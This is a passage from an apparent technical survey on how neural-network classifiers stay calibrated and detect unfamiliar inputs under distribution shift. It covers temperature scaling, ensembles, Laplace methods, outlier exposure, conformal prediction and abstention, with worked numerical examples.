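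Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested classifiers on unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimized. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was more confident on a randomly chosen real digit than on a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC, and it is 50% for an uninformative signal. Average confidence on noise depends a good deal on the network and the noise, and the digit network of Hein and colleagues averaged 46% on noise of another kind.

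| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
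| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier's answers on other characters are all wrong, so its confidence is far too high as a probability. That confidence still works well for telling those characters from digits. In the last two rows, the classifier labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Weblogs are written much like newspapers, so its high confidence on them may be mostly deserved, and the low AUROC isn't necessarily a fault.

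A high AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector is when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Using a news classifier's confidence to detect stories on unfamiliar subjects gave an AUROC of 92%, but only 4.5% of the test stories were on such subjects. Averaged over possible thresholds, roughly 56% of the stories flagged for low confidence were unfamiliar. Even so, five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described flagging low-confidence inputs as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

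### When confidence falls too slowly

Noise has no correct label, so testing whether confidence still matches accuracy requires changed inputs that do have correct answers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) corrupted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of intensity each. They also randomly replaced some of the category values in the inputs to a model trained on a dataset of 37 million examples to predict clicks on online advertisements. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary network with one whose temperature they had fitted to uncorrupted examples.

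| Dataset | Median ECE, ordinary | Median ECE, temperature scaling | Upper-quartile ECE, ordinary | Upper-quartile ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Advertisements | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, but it helped much less with the worst corruptions. It made calibration worse on the advertising data. Ensembles did best on both photograph datasets.

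Ovadia and colleagues also tested a more practical problem, identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. The classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria and were right about 80% of the time on those. The researchers then added fragments from 60 other classes to the test. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

Besides artificial damage, inputs can change because users' data is more varied than the developer's, as happens in many products. Li and Hoiem, whose cat-and-dog classifier appeared earlier, imitated this by leaving certain groups out of training and then testing on them. The right answer was always one of the classifier's possible outputs.

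| Task | Groups left out | Wrong answers, familiar and unfamiliar | ECE, familiar and unfamiliar | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Under 18 or over 59 | 2.8% and 14.7% | 0.013 and 0.109 | 0.004 and 0.087 |
| Cat or dog | 8 of 37 breeds | 1.6% and 9.5% | 0.010 and 0.078 | 0.004 and 0.060 |
| Mammal, bird, fish or herptile | Half the subclasses of each | 10.4% and 29.1% | 0.048 and 0.187 | 0.012 and 0.118 |

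On faces of an age missing from its training data, the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 85.3%. Its average confidence fell only from 98.5% to 96.2%, if all the miscalibration in the first row was overconfidence. When it was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times more likely to be wrong about these faces than about faces of ages it was trained on.

Temperature scaling also helped on the unfamiliar groups, but the temperature that suited familiar images was too low for them. Li and Hoiem therefore tried a temperature that rose with a score for how novel the image looked. When they fitted this method to familiar validation images, the estimated effect of novelty was usually zero, probably because those images contained too little novelty to learn from. When they fitted it to a mixture that included unfamiliar faces, the method did better than ordinary temperature scaling.

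A classifier can remain well calibrated on new data, as a fourth task shows. The classifier had to identify which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contained. Different people had compiled the familiar and unfamiliar collections, but both came from the website Flickr, and ECE rose only from 0.005 to 0.010.

### Newer and larger image models

All these networks are small and old by current standards. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, which suggested that progress in accuracy would make overconfidence worse. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, including the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use the convolutional layers of older image networks.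 The ECE of these two families also rose more slowly than that of the others as the researchers corrupted the photographs more heavily.

On clean ImageNet photographs, the larger models in most families had a somewhat higher ECE than the smaller ones, but on heavily corrupted photographs the larger models usually had a lower ECE, especially after temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, doubled the number of filters in an older network and found no improvement in calibration under medium or heavy corruption.

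More pretraining data did not consistently improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Accuracy rose with more data, but after temperature scaling the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They tested only ordinary photographs, so the effect of extra data on calibration for unfamiliar images remains unknown from this comparison. They suspect that architecture matters more, but they did not isolate its effect.

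The models that were more accurate on unfamiliar photographs were also better calibrated on them. The arithmetic at the start of this section offers one reason. If accuracy falls only from 95% to 90% and confidence from 96% to 93%, the gap between them is just 3 points. A larger model can look better calibrated simply because it makes fewer new errors, even if its confidence is no more responsive to the errors it does make.

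Researchers can see how responsive a model's confidence is only by changing its inputs until its accuracy collapses. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) did this with satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They used 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. For each task, they trained only a final linear layer and left the encoder unchanged.

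On clean images the two pretrained groups performed almost identically. The satellite encoders had an accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, and those pretrained on ordinary photographs had 83.9% and 0.038. Lehmann and colleagues then added simulated cloud in five grades. At the third grade, average accuracy across the 16 encoders was 34%. ECE had risen to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the others, nearly always from overconfidence. At the fifth grade, with cloud over the whole image, accuracy was 15%. Such low accuracy is understandable, but confidence should have fallen too, and the ECE of individual encoders ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

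When tested on satellite images, encoders pretrained on such images had higher average ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs at every grade of cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' internal numbers changed less when the image deteriorated, so little information about the damage may have reached the final layer. This is a correlation among 15 encoders, and Panopticon is an exception. Its internal numbers changed little, yet it was the least overconfident. The two groups also differ in architecture and size. Training on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred or recoloured copies, which could explain part of the difference.

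Scale and broad pretraining therefore seem mostly to widen the range of inputs that are familiar to a model. Larger models stay accurate under heavier corruption, and their confidence stays roughly right as long as their accuracy holds. The satellite results give no reason to think that pretraining makes confidence collapse when accuracy does. Applying this to the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 is an extrapolation. The nearest evidence is that CLIP, an earlier model pretrained on images and text, was well calibrated for its accuracy on ordinary photographs. A model trained on millions of drawings may also do well on a test set of drawings without being any better at recognizing inputs unlike its training data.

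### Why a correction fitted to familiar data can fail

Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures to 400 clean images per dataset. On images with the third grade of cloud, this raised the average ECE of the satellite encoders from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the other pretrained encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. The encoders were already nearly calibrated on clean images, so temperatures fitted to those images made little correction.

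A theoretical result for graph networks gives a more exact account of what goes wrong. These networks classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments, using the features of each node's neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analysed a simple version with two equally common classes, in which the classifier averages the features of many neighbours and applies a linear rule. Suppose the classifier is calibrated on the graph it was trained on. For an answer with logit $z$ on a new graph,

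$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa z}},$$

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h'-1)\,\bigl(1+4h(1-h)\rho\bigr)}{(2h-1)\,\bigl(1+4h'(1-h')\rho\bigr)}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of links in the training graph that join two nodes of the same class, and $h'$ is the same share in the new graph. $\rho$ measures how clearly the features separate the classes compared with the noise in the features. The classifier is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if $\kappa$ is above 1.

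When $h = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.28 if only 60% of links in the new graph join nodes of the same class. An answer with a logit of 3 then has a confidence of 95% but is right only 70% of the time, because neighbours now predict a node's class less well. If the share rises to 90% instead, $\kappa$ is about 1.6 and the same answer is right 99% of the time, so a change in the inputs can also produce underconfidence. But extra noise in the features always makes $\kappa$ less than 1.

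In this model, a temperature of $1/\kappa$ removes the miscalibration completely. But $\kappa$ depends on the new graph, so a developer who has only labeled data from the old graph cannot fit it.

Bahi also added noise to the features of five real graphs and tested logistic regression on them. A temperature fitted to correct labels from the noisy graph lowered the ECE to 0.024 or less on all five. A temperature fitted to the original data lowered the ECE on four of the five, a better result than one would expect from Bahi's general argument. On the fifth, roman-empire, it raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.206.

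That exception probably occurred because temperature scaling raised the confidence of a classifier that was already overconfident. Without added noise, the classifier for roman-empire was underconfident by 7 points, so a temperature fitted there would be below 1 and would raise its confidence. With strong noise, the same classifier was overconfident by as much as 57 points. This change from underconfidence to overconfidence also contradicts Bahi's remark that the gap never changed sign. The same mechanism may explain why Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of recent image networks on heavily corrupted photographs, since those networks are underconfident on uncorrupted ones.

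Without labels from the new graph, one can try to estimate accuracy there and choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal the estimate. Bahi's method for this roughly halved the miscalibration in simulations but was unreliable on real graphs. On one of them, it estimated the accuracy as 81% when it was 38%. The method then adjusted average confidence to 81%, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

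### How far to trust the measurements

Which model looks best calibrated can depend on the test. Among the encoders Lehmann and colleagues tested, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE (0.09) at the third level of cloud. Its ECE was also 0.09 at the third level of motion blur, but there it ranked in the middle, and another encoder had an ECE of 0.04.

Researchers also disagree about whether calibration on familiar images predicts calibration on unfamiliar ones. Minderer and colleagues found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on several collections of unusual photographs. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their satellite encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the third grade of cloud. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The choice of models may explain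 part of the difference. Minderer and colleagues' 180 models varied widely in quality, whereas the satellite encoders were so alike on clean images that there was little difference to rank.

ECE becomes less reliable as accuracy falls. Suppose a bin contains 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier. The measured accuracy will differ from the confidence by chance, by about 1.7 points on average if each prediction has a 95% chance of being right and about 4 points if each has a 50% chance. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of their direction, so a less accurate classifier appears worse calibrated. Using more bins makes the problem worse because each bin contains fewer predictions. Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family of networks, whether the more accurate members had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins.

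Chance alone can raise the measured ECE, but not by enough to explain the largest results. The smallest test sets of Lehmann and colleagues had about 1,000 images, divided into 15 bins. With test sets of that size, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of at most about 0.05, whereas they measured 0.400 under cloud. But chance could easily account for an ECE difference of 0.01 between two models. Such a difference may not matter much anyway. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, and assumed that a user could decline to use the least confident answers for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty unless the user declined more than about 70% of the answers.

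An average can also hide the most harmful errors. Suppose a classifier gives 500 of 1,000 inputs a confidence of 99%, and 30 of those answers are wrong. That is six times the 5 errors expected from a calibrated classifier, but it adds only 0.025 to the ECE. Li and Hoiem therefore separately reported the error rate among answers with at least 99% confidence, which is the rate that increased twelvefold for faces of unfamiliar ages.

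None of these experiments followed a predictor in use, where someone acted on its confidence and bore the consequences. Hospitals are an obvious place to study this. D'Amour and colleagues have come closest so far by testing an eye-disease network on a new type of camera, but they did not report what happened to patients.

Lehmann and colleagues simulated a common use of confidence, passing the least confident answers to a person. On clean images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. As the corruption grew heavier, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest by less and less, until the benefit disappeared. For a few of the most overconfident encoders, the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

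## Methods that lower confidence or abstain where data are missing

When a model's confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, as on the heavily clouded satellite images, a developer has to lower that confidence where training data are missing or find another basis for declining to answer.

### Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary training loss does not depend on what a classifier returns for inputs outside its training set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a term that does. Their method needs a second collection of inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ that belong to none of the $K$ classes, and it minimizes

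$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'_j)\Bigr).$$

The second term is lowest when the model assigns every class a probability of $1/K$ on every outlier. With ten classes, an outlier adds $2.3\lambda$ to the loss if each class gets 10%, and $6.1\lambda$ if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally.

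Hendrycks and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network with outliers drawn from 80 million small web images, then tested it on kinds of image found in neither collection. A confidence threshold set to catch 95% of these unfamiliar images also wrongly flagged 34.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs before the extra training and 9.5% after it. For CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers also became better at flagging emojis.

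This success depends on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the network memorized the noise and became no better at detecting other foreign images.

Hein and colleagues chose noise to avoid relying on a particular collection of images. Half of each training batch was blurred noise, on which the network learned to spread its probability evenly. In an adversarial version, an algorithm first searched around each noise image for the small change that most raised the network's confidence, and the network then trained on the altered image.

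| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence, ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both kinds of noise training greatly lowered the network's confidence on house numbers without making it less accurate on CIFAR-10. But neither changed its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which have the same kind of structure as its training images. A little of that confidence is understandable, since CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks. Far from the data, the network still became overconfident after adversarial noise training, but a random image had to be scaled up by a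 factor of 45.3, rather than 8.1, before the network was 99.9% confident.

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low confidence on unfamiliar images, can also make it worse at classifying unusual images of familiar things. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on images that showed the same classes with a changed appearance.

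In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, obtain a guarantee by adding a second network, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar. The final probability of class $y$ is

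$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

Because $p_{\text{class}}$ is at most 1, the confidence is at most $q(x) + (1-q(x))/K$. With ten classes and $q(x) = 0.2$, the limit is 28%. Meinke and colleagues compute an upper bound on $q$ that holds for all small changes to an input, by tracking the lowest and highest values each unit can take through the network. If that bound is 0.2, no small change to the input can raise the confidence above 28%.

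The second network's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU outputs it receives are never negative, so its logit cannot exceed its bias. If any of those outputs keeps growing, the logit falls without limit, $q$ tends to 0 and the confidence tends to $1/K$. This avoids the runaway confidence of ordinary ReLU networks.

But the second network also learns from stand-ins. If it gives a Devanagari letter a $q$ of 0.9, the limit on confidence is 91%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

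Some training methods use no stand-ins. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that the ECE of several networks reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. One was Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Their method freezes a copy of the network at that early stage, then continues training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. A second penalty keeps predictions close to those indicated by the copy's internal features.

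In their tests on eight models, this method gave better calibration than earlier methods. There was substantial room for improvement, since ordinary training left a network with an ECE of 9.19% on CIFAR-100. However, the frozen copy learned from the same examples as the final network, so its low confidence mostly reflects familiar inputs that are hard to classify, and it has no evidence about new kinds of input.

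### Averaging over several networks

Networks that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on strange ones, and averaging turns this disagreement into lower confidence. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give a short recipe:

1. Train about five networks on the whole training set with a proper loss, each from different random starting parameters and with the examples in a different order.
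2. For a new input, average the probabilities that the networks give to each class.

To predict a number, each network returns a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If five networks predict 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, each with a variance of 4, the ensemble predicts 14 with a variance of 4 + 8 = 12.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that giving each network a different random sample of the data made the results worse, probably because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

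On any input, however unlike the training data, the log loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of its members, because $-\log p$ is a convex function of $p$. If two networks assign probabilities of 99% and 1% to the correct class, their average loss is 2.31, while the averaged prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

An ensemble can still be overconfident, because all its members may be sure of the same wrong answer. Ensembles did best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust when the inputs change.

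The Laplace method averages over infinitely many versions of a single trained network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, apply it only to the last layer. They replace that layer's trained weights $\mu$ with a Gaussian distribution centred on $\mu$. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ assigns large variance to directions where changing the weights would hardly affect the fit to the training data.

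Let $\phi$ be the list of features that the earlier layers compute for an input. With two classes, the ordinary logit is $\mu^\top\phi$, and averaging approximately changes it to

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}.$$

The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$. As an input moves away from the data, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to $\phi$, so $z$ approaches a limit. In the earlier example with a logit of $2x$, the ordinary confidence was 99.995% at $x = 5$. If the weight of 2 has a variance of 1, the confidence there is 95.4%, and it stays below 96.1% for all $x$.

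In general, $|\mu^\top\phi|$ is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$, and $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction that the data pin down best. Therefore

$$|z| \le \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

The bound can be too weak to prevent overconfidence. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, it limits confidence to 83% if $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1, but only to 99.99999% if $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01.

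In "Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks", Kristiadi and colleagues prove their theorem only for two classes, but they also tested networks with ten and 100 classes on noise images multiplied by 2,000. Average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 99.5% to 5.9% for the CIFAR-100 network. It fell only from 100.0% to 99.9% for the handwritten-digit network, so "fixes" in the title is too strong.

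The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%. Much of this drop was a general lowering of confidence, because confidence on CIFAR-10 test photographs also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The probability that the network assigned higher confidence to a CIFAR-10 photograph than to a house number rose only slightly, from 95.8% to 96.4%.

These results also rely on stand-ins for missing data. $\Sigma$ depends on the spread assumed for the weights before training, which Kristiadi and colleagues chose to give high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on random noise.

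More training data shrinks $\Sigma$, which brings the averaged network closer to the ordinary one. Li and colleagues saw this effect in a Laplace classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting out-of-distribution images as its training set grew. More photographs of dogs reduce uncertainty about the weights that separate dogs from trucks, but they don't justify more confidence about a picture that shows neither.

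### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can instead leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. One natural detector uses a density model, a generative model that learns the probability density of the training distribution, and flags every input with a low density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) concluded that density alone cannot identify a model's training set or inputs like it. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also observed this result.

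Part of the reason is that in high-dimensional data the densest points are not typical. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero point has a density about $e^{500}$ times that of a typical sample, but samples almost never fall near it. Images of house numbers have a similar average pixel value to CIFAR-10 photographs but less variation, so they lie closer to the dense middle.

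Li and colleagues add that even a perfect density model cannot give the probability that an input $x$ is foreign. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio of $x$'s density among foreign inputs to its density among familiar ones, and the model gives only the latter. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign ones come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar inputs ranks a foreign number as stranger than a familiar one 86% of the time. A wrong model centred far below zero does so 92% of the time, because it ranks larger numbers as stranger.

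In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues began a theory of whether some detector would always work, given enough familiar data. They extended it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable for a collection of possible situations if an algorithm that sees only familiar examples gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error in every situation as the number of examples grows.

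No algorithm can always learn to detect foreign inputs when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a tenth of all digits are 1s drawn as plain vertical strokes, and every foreign input is a letter l drawn the same way. A classifier that accepts strokes is wrong on every foreign input, and one that rejects them is wrong on a tenth of the digits. Rejecting is better if more than one input in eleven is foreign, and accepting is better if fewer are. The training digits are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

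Fang and colleagues prove that detecting foreign inputs can be impossible to learn even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Their theorem applies if the available classifiers can reject any given input, can accept infinitely many, and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of the classifiers' complexity, is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. Ordinary supervised learning succeeds when this number is finite, but a detector must also reject foreign inputs that could appear in any gap between familiar ones.

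If the familiar data come from one of finitely many known distributions, detecting foreign data is learnable exactly when a single classifier can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on all the foreign populations being considered. This condition is plausible for digits and landscape photographs, but not for digits and letters. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

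Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, called non-uniform learning. Under this definition, the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to another, so a developer may not know when there are enough.

Most current detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on a classifier's own outputs or features, and Li and colleagues argue that these measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means that the classifier is unsure which of its labels fits. It can be unsure about an ordinary ImageNet photograph, such as one of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, because several labels are right. Confidence distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

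Distance between features has the opposite weakness, because a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, a task that didn't require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A detector based on the network's features separated dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

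Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign photographs, which no real detector could do, and treated its remaining error as a lower limit on the error of real detectors. For the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, this error was still over 5% on foreign photographs that resemble ImageNet. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the limit may be lower than they suggest. The actual detectors did worse, and across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the foreign ones.

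This is consistent with the high AUROC figures that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for noise and scenes. Those inputs happen to differ from the training data in ways that the classifier's features capture, but a developer cannot tell from familiar data whether the next unfamiliar input will also differ in such ways.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged and returns a set of labels, which is larger when the classifier is less reliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version. It needs $n$ labeled examples not used in training and a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the label's probability. The set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold. This threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th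 smallest score among the correct labels of the $n$ examples, chosen so that the sets miss the correct label at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

Suppose a hospital has nine labeled scans, and the scores of their right labels are

$$0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.55,\ 0.70,\ 0.90.$$

For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A new scan with probabilities of 55% for "healthy", 35% for "cyst" and 10% for "tumour" gets the set {healthy, cyst}. A scan with 95% for "healthy" gets only that label.

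If the ten scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The probability is therefore 8/10 that it is among the eight smallest and so does not exceed the threshold. The proof works for any classifier, however overconfident.

Exchangeability fails when the new scan comes from a different population. If the scan comes from a machine the hospital was not using when it collected the nine scans, its score may well be larger than all of theirs. A digit classifier that assigns 99% probability to a Devanagari letter being a 3 returns the set {3}, and even the largest possible set would leave out the letter because it contains only digits.

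Like calibration, the guarantee is an average. Zhou and colleagues point out that sets can reach 90% coverage by containing the right answer in the 90% of cases that a model has memorized and missing it in all the others, much like the answers about birthdays.

### Using data from the new population

If the developer knows how the population has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each labeled example by the density of its input in the new population divided by its density in the old one, and weights the new input the same way. The threshold is the lowest score for which the examples scoring at or below it hold at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

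Suppose the old machine produces a quarter of the scans at the first hospital but three quarters at the second. Each old-machine scan then has a weight of 3, and each new-machine scan a weight of 1/3. If two of the nine examples come from the old machine, the nine have a total weight of 8.33. A new scan from the old machine adds 3, and 80% of the resulting 11.33 is 9.07. The nine examples weigh less than this in total, so the set has to contain every label. The guarantee still holds, but two scans from the old machine are too few to make it informative. If a machine were missing from the first hospital's data, its scans would have infinite weight.

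Calibration has a similar remedy. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that when only the inputs change, calibration carries over to the new population exactly when inputs with the same confidence have the same average true probability in both populations. The mix of scanners changed this average in the earlier example. Dong and colleagues note that the populations need not match in any other respect, whereas reweighting tries to match them completely and becomes unstable when some weights are very large.

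The method turns the condition into an extra training loss that penalizes differences between the two averages. It needs unlabeled inputs from the new population, and the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of bins divided by the square of the permitted error. For 15 bins and a permitted error of 1%, that is 150,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

An additional network layer estimates the true probabilities, but it learns only from labels in the old population. If the new inputs are very different from the old ones, these estimates are extrapolations, and the loss can be low even when the confidence is wrong.

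Labels from the new population are more informative. Zhou and colleagues assume that the developer has a small labeled sample from it but knows nothing about how the two populations differ. They use half of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original classifier is right on a given input. With two classes, if the audit model gives the original answer a 70% chance of being right, that answer gets a probability of 0.7 and the other answer gets 0.3. The other half of the sample sets the conformal threshold, so the average guarantee holds in the new population even if the audit model is poor.

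A second version of the method sets thresholds so that coverage also holds separately where the audit model expects the classifier to be reliable and where it doesn't. Among the inputs that are truly unreliable, coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - (1+\alpha)\,\frac{\text{share of inputs in the wrong group}}{\text{share of truly unreliable inputs}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a fifth of the inputs are unreliable, and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guarantee falls from 90% to 79%. The rarer the unreliable inputs are, the more accurate the audit model has to be. A shift after the developer collects the sample removes the guarantee.

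### Declining to answer

Since many functions can fit the same data, a cautious predictor would answer only when all of them give the same answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a theory of learning on this idea. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it is shown the right answer. With high probability, all the answers it gives must be accurate, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

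When the right answers follow a fixed rule without noise and the learner has a finite list of candidate functions, the algorithm keeps all the candidates that fit the answers so far. If they agree on the new input, it outputs their common answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and then receives the right answer, which eliminates at least one candidate. With $N$ candidates it therefore outputs "I don't know" at most $N - 1$ times.

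In the oatmeal example, all six observed kinds were bland. A learner that considers all 256 labelings must abstain on the two remaining kinds. If it instead assumes that one of the three features alone decides the taste, or that all bowls taste the same, it has only eight candidates to consider. Any rule based on one feature makes four of the eight kinds tasty, so at least two of the six observed kinds would have been tasty. The observations therefore rule out every candidate except "never tasty", and the learner predicts that both missing kinds are bland. These predictions are certain to be right if the assumption is true, but otherwise they may be wrong without any warning.

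A learner that is never allowed to be wrong may have to abstain very often. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 combinations opens a lock. Such a learner can have to answer "I don't know" 999 times, while one that always predicts that a combination won't open the lock makes at most one mistake.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, reduce the price by allowing a few errors and letting the learner look at a batch of new inputs, without labels, before it answers. The new inputs can come from anywhere. The algorithm has three steps:

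1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the training data.
2. Search for another function of the same family that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, counting only those not yet set aside.
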